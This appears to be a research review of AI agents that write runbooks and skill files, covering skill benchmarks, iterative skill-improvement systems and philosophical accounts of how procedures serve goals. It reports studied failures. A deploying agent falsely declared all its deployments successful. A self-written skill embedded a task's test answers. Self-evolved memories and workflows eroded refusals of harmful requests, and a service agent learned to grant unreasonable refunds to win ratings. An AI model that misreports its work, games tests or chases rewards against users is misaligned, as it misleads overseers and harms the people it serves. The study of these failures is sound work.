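These incidents came one at a time, although each could involve several faults. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and scored ten methods on grouping alerts, finding causes and making repairs. The best scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed table of rules with no language model came second with 33.5, ahead of several agents that reasoned about each fault. The agents ran on inexpensive models, at less than $8 a run, so agents with stronger models might have beaten the rules. In the main test, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended on their own.

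### The goals given to the writing agents

A writing agent can judge a runbook only by the goal it has been given, and these goals differ in scope.

| Agent | What it writes | Its goal | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's comparing agent | Proposed edits | Find what the runbooks lacked when engineers resolved a ticket | One ticket |
| Nissist and StepFly | Structured versions of existing guides | Make the steps in the guides easier to find and carry out | One guide or a collection of them |
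| FixItFlow | New guides | Help engineers resolve incidents like earlier ones | One team's past incidents |
| SDO | Playbooks and detectors | Keep an application healthy, as a person has defined it | One service |
| Google's playbook agents | Edits and new playbooks | Improve playbooks according to their use in incidents | Many services |

Google comes closest to giving its agents the company's aims. Google Cloud requires every AI system in reliability engineering to serve at least one of five aims, which include less repetitive work for engineers, more reliable services and lower operating costs. But this is a requirement for the people who build the systems, and Google does not say that an agent consults the aims when it revises a playbook.

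SDO has the clearest representation of a goal. A person describes in ordinary language what it means for the application to be healthy, and an agent called the health judge turns the description into automatic checks. The agent that makes repairs cannot change these checks to declare success early. To test the value of a separate judge, Li and colleagues had SDO deploy 11 applications from their source code with and without it. All 11 worked with the judge, but only four worked without it, even though the deploying agent declared all 11 deployments successful. Some of the failed applications lacked databases they needed. The agent had focused so much on technical details that it lost track of the overall objective.

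None of these goals would necessarily lead an agent to question the engineer's rule about spare servers. A runbook might tell staff to keep two spares for a service nobody uses any more. If staff had followed it, Amazon's comparing agent would find no gap between the runbook and their actions. FixItFlow could turn their past orders into a clearer guide to buying servers. SDO would keep the service healthy for as long as its instructions required.

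*Intent-based System Design and Operation* proposes starting from more basic reasons for a procedure. People would model what a service requires in operation, and software would use this model and the current state of the system to generate instructions for handling incidents. Such software could drop the rule about spares, but like Auxon, it would depend on people to keep the requirements up to date.

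## Skill files written by people and by AI agents

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when it is relevant to a task. It resembles a runbook, but it is written for an AI agent and can cover almost any subject, from flood risk to investment fund filings. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. By the following spring, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had counted about two million skills in public collections, though some may be duplicates.

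### What a skill contains

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which starts with the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and examples, but about 60% of the skills that Li and colleagues could download consisted of SKILL.md alone.

An agent works inside a harness, the program that connects a language model to files, commands and other tools. According to *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent at first sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If it judges that a skill would help with the current task, it loads the full instructions, then opens the scripts and references as it needs them. A skill with a poor description may therefore have no effect, however good its instructions are.

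A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also contain procedural knowledge. Unlike the weights, a skill is text, so a person can correct one step by editing a line, and another model can use it. A tool is usually a single function that the agent calls, such as a web search, whereas a skill can explain which tools to use, in what order, and how to check the result. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, classifies a function as a tool if someone else supplies it and as a skill if the agent writes, tests and maintains it.

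Tao and colleagues published an agent-written skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene. The scene consists of meshes (pieces of surface) arranged in groups. The agent using the skill must write one file for each mesh and a merged file for each group. The skill's lines cover all four grades of content from the stockroom table.

| Words from the skill | Content |
|---|---|
| "Merge the transformed geometries" | Action |
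| "For a scene module that exports `createScene()`, use the bundled exporter" | Action with its condition |
| "each OBJ contains vertices and faces" | Subgoal, which the agent must check before it finishes |
| "will misplace parts in world space" | Reason for converting each mesh's coordinates to those of the whole scene |

The reason would help a reader adapt the step to another file format. But nothing in the skill explains what the parts are for. Its highest-level stated goal is to pass the tests that the verifier program runs on the output.

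More of the reasoning is in a separate proposal that the writing agent had to submit with the skill. According to the proposal, all 60 single-mesh files passed the test, but a merged file failed because the exporter assigned meshes to the wrong groups and left out part of their coordinates. The agent also predicted the effect of the change and stated what result would disprove the prediction. An agent that later loads the skill does not receive the proposal, just as the operators at Farley work from procedures without the background documents.

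### How much skills help

SkillsBench measures whether skills improve an agent's work. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and a program checks each result. Contributors had to write skills for a class of problems, without giving away the answer to any particular task. The task instructions never mention a skill, so the agent has to find it.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran three of the models in two harnesses each, for a total of 18 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 (GLM 5.1). Earlier versions of the benchmark gave other figures, which some surveys repeat, and other researchers have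 used selections of 83 or 85 tasks, so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

The gains were largest where a skill supplied a specialized procedure that the models did not use on their own. In one task, the agent uses river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill names the U.S. Geological Survey's standard distribution and gives the function calls for it. With the skill, 68.5% of attempts passed.

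On 13 of the 87 tasks, however, agents did worse with the skills. Some skills led them to use an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach they would have chosen themselves. Others required software that the agents could not debug. Li and colleagues found that a common cause was skills that prescribe one correct method without specifying when it applies or what to do if it fails. They suggest that every skill should include its limits, the resources it is likely to use and a simpler fallback.

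Results improved by about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills, but by only 0.7 on tasks with the longest skills. The longest group contained only five tasks, and each length group had different tasks, so length may not be the cause. If it is, the result supports Rees's complaint about playbooks that are too detailed.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills in three of the configurations. They divided the work between two sessions:

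1. A writer received the task without the human-written skills, along with Anthropic's own skill for writing skills. Its instructions were to produce something reusable and not to solve the task.
2. A solver started with an empty conversation. It received the task and the new skills, but none of the writer's reasoning.

Using separate sessions to write a skill and solve the task limits the solver to what the writer recorded. In a single session, the agent could also use anything it had worked out while writing but left out of the file, so a good result would be weak evidence of the skill's quality.

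| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues examined a few runs, mostly ones with extreme differences between conditions, and found three causes.

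- **Solvers did not open the skills.** In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, read or mentioned them.
- **Writing took the place of solving.** Claude Code carried out both sessions within one run. In a task about exporting a 3D scene, the writer had already made a correct export in a temporary folder, but it obeyed the instruction not to solve the task. The run ended while it was still writing the skill.
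- **Some skills contained confident mistakes.** One task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The writer asserted that the scan was in millimetres and built a conversion into a script. Two solvers ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill for this task warns, "Do not assume millimeters".

The scanned-object example is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept millimetres. It still shows that a reader who can reason may not do so when a script gives an answer.

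The first cause also doesn't fully explain the result, because a skill that nobody opens should not lower the score by 11 points. Some runs were missing from the self-written condition, but at most 8 out of 261 in any configuration, which is too few to account for the drop. The experiment therefore shows that this way of producing skills failed, but it provides less evidence about the quality of what the agents wrote.

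One self-written skill succeeded where the human-written one failed because it contained the answers to that particular task, which was to repair a web page whose layout jumped around. The writer had worked in the same folder as the task, and its skill named the faulty components and listed every label that the test would check. The skill would be of little use for another page.

In two other studies, the model wrote a skill and solved the task in the same session, so it still had the reasoning behind the skill while solving the task. Writing a skill first made little difference in either study. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 32.0% of tasks with skills it had just written and 30.6% without any. Tao and colleagues used a later model, GPT-6 Luna, which passed 42.9% with its own skills and 45.5% without any.

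### Improving a skill by testing it

Tao and colleagues' system, Skill∞, does much better by testing and revising what an agent writes. It starts with an almost empty skill that only identifies the task. An agent called the meta agent then improves the skill by repeating six steps:

1. It reads the record of earlier versions, their scores and the decisions about them.
2. It has another agent attempt training tasks with the current skill, and looks for the cause of each failure.
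3. It writes one or two new versions, each with a proposal like the one for the 3D scene.
4. It has each version scored on a separate set of tasks.
5. It sends each version to a reviewer that has not seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never load, or that are unusable as written.
6. It decides which version to continue from, or stops.

The meta agent may write at most four new versions of a skill. Tao and colleagues then tested the finished skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna running in Codex.

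| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Agent, immediately before solving the task | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Skill∞, with its original instructions for improving skills | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, after improving those instructions | 60.7% |

The last row is the recursive part. The six steps are themselves instructions in a skill, called the meta-skill, so the meta agent can apply them to the meta-skill as well. It runs the meta-skill on several practice problems, each of which is to improve some other skill, and scores it by the average improvement:

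score of the meta-skill = average of (final skill's score − starting skill's score)

If three skills scored 0, 0.2 and 0.4 before a meta-skill was applied and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 afterward, the meta-skill's own score would be the average gain, (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

The sixth step of the original meta-skill had a weakness. While working on the 3D scene, the meta agent had accepted two versions in a row even though the same merged file still failed. It therefore added a rule that it could accept a version with a tied score only if the run showed progress on the failure the change was meant to fix. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. Under the finished meta-skill, 54% of tied versions were accepted, compared with 83% under the original.

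Unlike the keep-service library, the meta-skill describes its end, because it contains the formula for the score. An agent following the meta-skill uses that formula to choose between versions, so the meta-skill is a goal-representing component for improving skills. The agent can rewrite any of the meta-skill's instructions, but it cannot change the scoring.

The optimized skills lead human-written ones by 4.3 points, or between three and four tasks out of 83. They did much better in mathematics and media but worse in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. They also stayed ahead when Tao and colleagues changed the model to GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they changed the harness to OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%).

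However, the meta agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks and watch other agents fail at those tasks, whereas the human authors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark. The result shows how much an author can gain from watching readers use a document, and human authors might gain from this too.

### What the tests contribute

CoEvoSkills, a system by Zhang and colleagues, allows a closer look at which kind of feedback matters. One agent writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task. A second agent, the surrogate verifier, is given the task and the results but neither the skill nor the first agent's reasoning. It writes its own tests, and when one fails, it explains the likely cause and suggests a repair. Once the results pass all of these tests, the benchmark's hidden tests run in a fresh workspace and return only "pass" or "fail". If the result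 is "fail", the verifier has to write harder tests.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier, the pass rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1%. Li's survey describes this as the cleanest experiment of its kind. The writer was still told whether the hidden tests had passed, so it mainly lost the diagnosis. The table lists this result with the others for Claude Opus 4.6.

| How the skill came about | Pass rate |
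|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| The agent wrote it in one attempt | 32.0% |
| The agent drafted, tested and revised it alone, at least three times | 34.1% |
| The agent also learned whether the hidden tests passed | 41.1% |
| People wrote it | 53.5% |
| The agent also received the verifier's diagnoses | 71.1% |

The figure without the verifier comes from a single run. The same hidden tests decided when a skill was finished and then scored it on the same task, an advantage the human authors did not have. The 71.1% is therefore partly the result of repeated attempts at the same tests. This matters less for the comparison with 41.1%, because the writer had the hidden results in both cases.

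An agent that writes a skill without testing it can record only what it already believes, including its mistakes. Testing can add something the writer did not know. The reason given in the 3D scene skill, for example, came from a failed merged file that revealed which coordinates were missing. Simulation helped writers of hierarchical task network methods in the same way, by rejecting their faulty plans.

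Tests also show whether an agent opens a skill. Skill∞ installs each version as a user would and does not tell the agent to load it, so a skill the agent never opens shows up as a failure. The meta agent can then rewrite the skill's description. This addresses the most common problem Li and colleagues found in the runs with Codex and Gemini CLI.

Models can benefit from such skills without having taken part in the tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the skills developed with Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models, and their pass rates rose by 35 to 44 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from 10.4% to 54.5%. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with these skills and 69.8% with skills it had developed itself, so a small part of the benefit depended on matching the skill to the model using it. The skills were developed on these same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

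The tests still define what counts as success, so a test for two spare servers would not reveal that the service had no users.

### What builds up in a self-written library

A library can get worse even if each skill was useful when the agent added it. Li describes an experiment in which performance fell sharply once a library held more than roughly 64 to 128 skills, because the agent had trouble picking the right one. In the SkillFlow-Bench benchmark, agents start with no skills, then write and repair their own over a series of related tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 71.1%. Kimi K2.5 used its skills about two-thirds of the time but gained only 0.6 points, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6.0 points. Some agents kept adding skills they did not need, or built on a faulty one without correcting it.

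Li argues that a library therefore needs ways to merge and remove skills as well as add them, which the Amazon runbook system also lacked. The library should also record which run or test justified each skill, so that someone can repeat the test when circumstances change. Ordinary version histories record who changed a file and when, but not this evidence.

Self-written material can also change how an agent behaves in situations its author was not considering. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied two such cases. In one, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software faults and wrote down the strategies it had learned. In the other, a program spent 20 rounds revising a workflow, a fixed sequence of calls to Qwen2.5-72B, to make it better at coding. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful software. They also tried adding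 a sentence to the prompt that told the first system to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

| | Before | After | After, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Strategies in memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Revised workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
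| Revised workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The models' weights stayed the same, so the changes came from the added text and the new sequence of calls. The comparison does not show which feature of the strategies weakened the refusals. A long list of coding advice from any author might have had a similar effect.

In a third experiment, a customer service agent acquired something like a new aim. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept a memory of its actions and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

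To test other models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such histories by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. One agent, praised in its history for reassuring patients, told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Telling the models to use the histories only as references reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may respond differently.

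As Shao and colleagues describe it, the stored material contains no statement of the aim it came to serve. The service agent's memory held actions and ratings, and the agent itself linked refunds to success. The revised workflow had the model answer three times and then choose one answer. Shao and colleagues say this workflow looks innocuous, but the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Similarly, Cummins's chess program brought its queen out early without any instruction to do so.

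Someone who checked these files for a bad goal would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. Shao and colleagues recommend that a person review any attempt by an agent to change its basic goals, but that review would probably have missed both the refunds and the workflow, because neither involved an explicit change of goal. They also recommend running safety tests on every change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect. This is more likely to work because the tests examine what the agent does with the files.

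## Who did the reasoning: authors, selection, readers and AI writers

When a step in a procedure is useful, the author may have done the reasoning behind it in advance, or the reader may do part of it on the spot. Perhaps nobody did the reasoning, and the step lasted only because organizations that used it did well. An AI agent that writes a procedure may work from the organization's goal, from a narrower goal, or from what is usual in its training text.

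### Reasoning moved to an earlier time

The keep-service library contains nothing about customers, but the engineer who wrote it was thinking about them. So an artifact arguably never removes the part of an organization that represents the goal, and only moves it to an earlier time. Similarly, the Gapps compiler has the goal before the robot starts, and the robot then runs without it.

The argument is right about how the library came to be useful. If the engineer had wanted the service to survive three failures, the library would test for three spares. Its content depended on the engineer's goal, so we don't need to attribute the useful purchases to luck.

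How the engineer chose the number of servers is a poor guide to what happens to the library later. Suppose the engineer leaves in March and the service loses its last user in June. After that, the planner keeps buying the same servers whether the engineer reasoned carefully, copied the number from a former employer or picked it at random, because the engineer is no longer there to revise it.

The engineer may also not have known the reason for the number. People can hand down a recipe without understanding it, and Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), counts this among the most valuable features of language. If the engineer took the number from a colleague, who took it from a handbook, the author argument depends on someone further back having worked it out.

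Even a clear-headed author's intention does not settle what an artifact is for today. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) argued that an inventor is just another user, with no final authority over the invention's purpose. People use old irons as bookends, and an obsolete mainframe computer can serve as an anchor. Suppose the company's developers have started testing new releases on the two spare servers. The rule now serves an end that its author never considered. Someone who deleted it because failures no longer mattered would disrupt the testing. Dennett also denies that there must be one right answer about what a thing is for. A reader can doubt this further claim and still treat the author's intention as evidence only about the past.

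### Useful rules that nobody worked out

Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, however they arrived at their methods. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can therefore explain useful behaviour without supposing that anyone foresaw its results. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they look well informed although they were just lucky. If the petrol is moved to another road, the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed route.

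A rule about spare servers could spread in the same way. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, each keeps between zero and four spares out of habit, with 200 companies at each number. Companies with too few spares suffer ruinous outages, and those with too many waste money. The closure rates in this table are invented.

| Spares kept | Chance of closing each year | Companies left after 20 years | Companies left after 40 years |
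|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 24 | 3 |
| 2 | 4% | 88 | 39 |
| 3 | 6% | 58 | 17 |
| 4 | 9% | 30 | 5 |

The share of companies with two spares rises from 20% to about 43%, then to a little over 60%. No company has changed its rule or compared two spares with three. Someone who surveyed the industry after 40 years would find that most companies keep the best number of spares, and might well conclude that the companies had worked it out.

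Real managers also copy each other. Alchian described conventional markups and "orthodox" accounting ratios as codified imitations of successful firms. Copying also spares managers decisions that others might blame them for. Some copy badly and happen to improve on the original, so they innovate without knowing it. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, made routines the basic unit of a theory of this kind. A firm's routines contain its capabilities, largely as tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words. Routines therefore persist, and other firms find them hard to copy exactly. Firms search for new routines when the old ones do badly, and this search plays the role of mutation in biology.

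Dennett calls a reason that nobody has represented a "free-floating rationale". The caddis fly larva builds a sieve to catch food from water, and the sieve's features closely resemble those of a lobster trap. Trap-makers understood most of the reasons for their design and explained them to each other. The larva does not understand the reasons for its sieve, and they are not represented anywhere in the process of natural selection either. Similarly, there is a good reason for the imaginary companies' two-spare rule, but no company ever had that reason in mind. A step can therefore serve an end even if nobody has ever represented the connection between them.

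Selection of this kind rewards survival, which may not be what an organization wants, and it doesn't produce the best possible rule. Alchian pointed out that a firm needs only to make a profit and do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

### The wheel experiments

Laboratory experiments show how far people can improve something without understanding it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, carried out in Gothenburg, in which participants set the positions of four weights on a wheel's spokes to make it roll down a track faster. Ninety people took part in 18 chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed two settings with their times, and a short written theory, to the next person. By the fourth person in a chain,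 the wheel came close to its greatest possible speed.

The first version of the experiment, in Lille, also tested whether participants understood how the wheel works. Average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour along the chains, but scores on the ten-question test stayed between four and five. A review of such research, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), concludes that improvements can accumulate if people selectively copy successful solutions, even without an accurate idea of why they work.

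Högberg and colleagues reproduced the Lille result but object to drawing conclusions about thinking from it, because the experiment records only what people produce. They argue that causal reasoning is inseparable from learning from others. Every participant knew that the aim was a faster wheel and judged each try by it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can improve an artifact without knowing why it works, but not that they can do so without a goal.

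### Selection or forgotten design

If an auditor finds the two-spare rule with no reason attached, the rule itself may not show whether an author had a reason that others forgot or there never was one. Dennett imagined sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had shaped. The hen's neglect of its eggs would be a clue, but the swallow's preference for nesting on buildings could mislead them into thinking it was a pet. All the real biologists Dennett asked agreed that there are no sure marks of deliberate breeding.

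Long survival proves little about whether luck was the cause. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Alchian reports that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if they left the game to their heirs. (The chance that a pair lasts N tosses is about √(2/(πN)), which gives figures nearer 80 and 8.) Nobody can tell whether a company's age reflects luck without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

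The best evidence for selection would therefore be a record of many variants, including those that vanished, showing that successful variants became more common although few organizations changed the variant they used. Interviews cannot replace such a record. In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every employer reports making no change to the workforce. Firms that already had fewer workers for their capital now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average ratio of workers to capital falls anyway.

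A second kind of evidence comes from comparing features that affect performance with features that don't. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) describes research on 470 instruments that traced how the violin's sound holes changed over centuries from circles to f-shapes. The changes made the instruments more powerful and came in steps small enough to be copying errors. The outline of the body, which experts do not think affects the sound much, varied with the workshop where a maker had trained, as one would expect if errors simply accumulated.

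Yet the makers did care about the result. Makris, who studied the sound holes, explained in MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* that they clearly knew which instruments were better to copy, though nobody can tell whether they understood why. The research is therefore evidence that the makers didn't plan the f-hole, but not that they lacked a goal. Similarly, the decoration of canoes in Oceania changed more randomly than their structure, but according to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, selection there is hard to separate from biases in what people copy. Selection may not require anyone to judge the designs, since *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* suggests that Polynesian voyagers with better boats more often lived to pass on their designs.

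An auditor could compare how alarm thresholds and headings change over time in a collection of runbooks. If the thresholds settle on values that shorten outages while the headings vary without a pattern, some process is favouring the useful thresholds. The auditor would still have to find out whether engineers understood why those values worked, only noticed that they did, or lost their contracts when they used others.

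The anthropologist Robert Boyd proposed a test based on how strongly the past affects present practice. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* explains that intelligent people who design their own solutions should pay little attention to their ancestors' practices unless those are still the best. If old practices persist when they are no longer the best, people are probably copying. This test separates copying from continued reasoning, but it is less useful for the auditor's question, because a rule whose designer left ten years ago will persist just as strongly as one that never had a designer.

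Sudden changes are better evidence of design than gradual ones. A designer can go through a worse version to reach a better one, which selection among small changes cannot easily do. Suppose the steps in a runbook are to move traffic off a server, update the server and move the traffic back. The first step would be harmful without the last. If all three appear in one revision, someone probably planned them together, although Dennett allows that such a leap could also be luck.

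Companies can often answer the question more directly, because many runbooks have a revision history, a named author and old emails about them. Those records usually show that someone had at least a rough purpose in mind. Selection more plausibly explains why one company's runbook outlived another's, or why a guessed threshold stayed in place, than how a whole runbook came to exist.

### What the reader has to add

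Every procedure also depends on a reader who can apply it. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts both premises of a simple proof but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that as well, and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect these three with the conclusion, and so on without end.

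A stubborn clerk could do the same with a stock card that reads "When stock is down to 300 seals, order 300". There are 300 on the shelf, and the clerk does nothing. A manager could add a line telling clerks to carry out any instruction whose condition holds, but that is only another instruction to carry out, and at some point the clerk has to place the order without a further instruction.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and has practised up to 1,000. When asked to go further, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and believes this follows the same rule. The earlier examples fit both this continuation and the intended one. A teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too.

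Despite appearances, these examples suggest that an organization does not need someone to reason each time it follows a procedure. If applying a rule always took another piece of reasoning, nobody could ever apply one. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do. The clerk therefore has to contribute a trained response, but does not need any idea of what the seals are for.

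Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) provides better support for the reader argument. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, watched people use a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system inferred what they were doing from a stored plan and the few actions its sensors could detect, so its instructions often did not fit the situation. Suchman argued that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. Canoeists may plan a route through rapids in detail, but once in the water they have to respond to the current.

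A canoeist who leaves the planned route needs to know where it was meant to lead. The crew of the Palau also needed to know their goal after the gyrocompass failed, when the need to find the ship's position guided their search for a new routine. How much a reader must know about the goal therefore depends on how much the author left open. A reader told to "order 300 seals" has little to decide in an ordinary week, while one told to "keep enough seals" must decide nearly everything.

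### How far the machine reply reaches

A computer runs the keep-service library without deciding what any line of it means. Before Alan Turing, "computers" were people, many of them with degrees in mathematics. As Dennett puts it, Turing showed that a machine could do their calculations perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. The Tortoise's regress does not start in such a machine, because its circuits produce the next state without needing another premise.

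This is a good reply wherever a program can check the conditions and carry out the actions. The server planner, the autoscaler and Kaelbling's circuits all keep working without a reader who understands the end. But this does not show that the machine settles what counts as working correctly. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) considers a vending machine that rejects coins. Whether a rejection is an error depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. Similarly, if a fault makes the server planner skip every tenth purchase, the planner still does what its circuits make it do. To call this a fault, someone has to compare the purchases with what the company wanted.

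The reply applies less well when the reader is a language model. The model is a program, and the computer multiplies its weights without interpreting them, but the model reads a runbook in English. If the runbook contains "keep enough spares", the instruction is still vague, and the model has to decide how many are enough, much as a human engineer would.

### Four kinds of AI writer

An AI agent that writes a runbook for spare servers could arrive at "keep two spares" in at least four ways.

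| How the writer works | Goal represented during the writing | How long the representation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole goal | The organization's goal, as far as the instructions describe it | As long as something keeps using the description to revise the runbook |
| From a local goal | A narrower one, such as closing gaps in the runbook | As long as the agent keeps looking for gaps |
| By reproducing training text | Perhaps only that of producing a suitable document | Until the document is finished |
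| By small edits that a program keeps when a metric improves | A better value of the metric | As long as the scoring continues |

Suppose a company tells an agent to get customers their reports by eight every morning, and says it would accept one late morning a year to avoid paying for idle machines. The agent examines failure records, prices and delivery times, and works out that two spare machines are enough. The company now has a component that represents a goal again, and that goal is close to the company's own. But if the session ends and the file contains only "keep two spares", the company has the rule without that component, as it did when the engineer left, except that it can run the agent again. Saving the goal beside the rule helps a later reader, but like the mission statement on the stockroom wall, the saved goal has no effect until someone consults it.

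The description of the goal also needs interpreting. Dennett argued that if scientists found a sentence in someone's brain that stated an intention, they would still have to interpret it. The company's instructions don't specify whether "customers" includes its own sales staff, and an agent may reason correctly from a reading that the company did not intend.

A writer with a local goal resembles Darwin's dog breeders. According to Wasserman, Darwin thought much of breeding was "unconscious" selection. Someone who keeps pointers gets the best dogs available and breeds from the best of them without wishing to change the breed, but over centuries the breed changes. Agents that fill gaps in playbooks after incidents may have a similar effect. The agent represents the purpose of each edit, but nobody chooses the overall result. For example, a playbook might end up with twenty pages on database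 faults and nothing on when to shut the service down.

An agent may also write "keep two spares" because many runbooks in its training text contain something like it. In that case, the runbooks' authors did the means-end reasoning, and it fits their circumstances. Asking the agent for its reason will not show whether it derived the step or reproduced it, because the usual reason is probably in the training text too. The distinction applies to single steps more than to whole models, since a model that can derive a procedure from a goal may derive one line and reproduce the next from memory.

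The fourth kind looks most like Alchian's market. One program proposes small changes to a runbook, and another scores them and keeps each change that shortens the average repair. Neither has to represent why a change helps, so the rationale for a step may not be represented anywhere. But unlike the market, the scoring program does represent a goal, though only that of reducing the average repair time.

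Such a process can miss better runbooks. Dennett notes that selection only filters, so a good variant has to turn up before selection can favour it. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. Likewise, a better repair procedure may require two edits, and the first may slow repairs until the second is made. The process can also keep useless edits. If each of 100 useless edits has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about five will stay in the runbook, where a later reader may try to guess their purpose.

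### Testing whether anything revises the artifact

An organization could test these differences by removing the writer, changing the goal, or making the reason for a step false, and then seeing whether anyone or anything revises the artifact.

Removing the agent that writes the runbook shows whether it alone kept the runbook in line with the goal. If staff still revise the runbook after the agent stops, they represent the goal too. When testing a change of goal, the experimenter has to make the change where the organization records its goals. If the experimenter types the new goal straight into the agent's prompt, the test shows only that the agent follows its prompt. If the agent reads only its prompt, the person who updates that prompt connects the runbook with the organization's wider goal.

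Making a reason false is a way to tell copying from understanding, because the two often have the same results until the situation changes, as with the two stockrooms that order identical parts. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites Plato's example of a traveller to Larissa, who is better off knowing why a road leads there as well as which road to take.

Suppose the runbook's rule is to keep two spares, and the company wants to be short of machines less than 1% of the time. Machines fail at random, once every eight weeks on average, and staff order a replacement at once. If delivery takes L weeks, the number of machines awaiting replacement follows a Poisson distribution with mean L/8. The company is short whenever that number exceeds the number of spares.

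| Delivery time | Share of time short with two spares | Fewest spares that meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Less than 0.001% | 1 |
| Three weeks | 0.7% | 2 |
| Ten weeks | 13% | 4 |

The rule was right when delivery took three weeks. The experimenters now change the delivery time in the supplier's records, where an agent could find it, but don't mention the change. In one version delivery takes a day, so the second spare is a waste but nothing breaks. In the other it takes ten weeks, and shortages soon follow. The kinds of writer should respond differently.

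| Writer | Delivery falls to one day | Delivery rises to ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Has the whole goal and keeps checking the records | Changes two to one | Changes two to four, perhaps before any shortage |
| Had the whole goal but ran only once | Leaves two | Leaves two |
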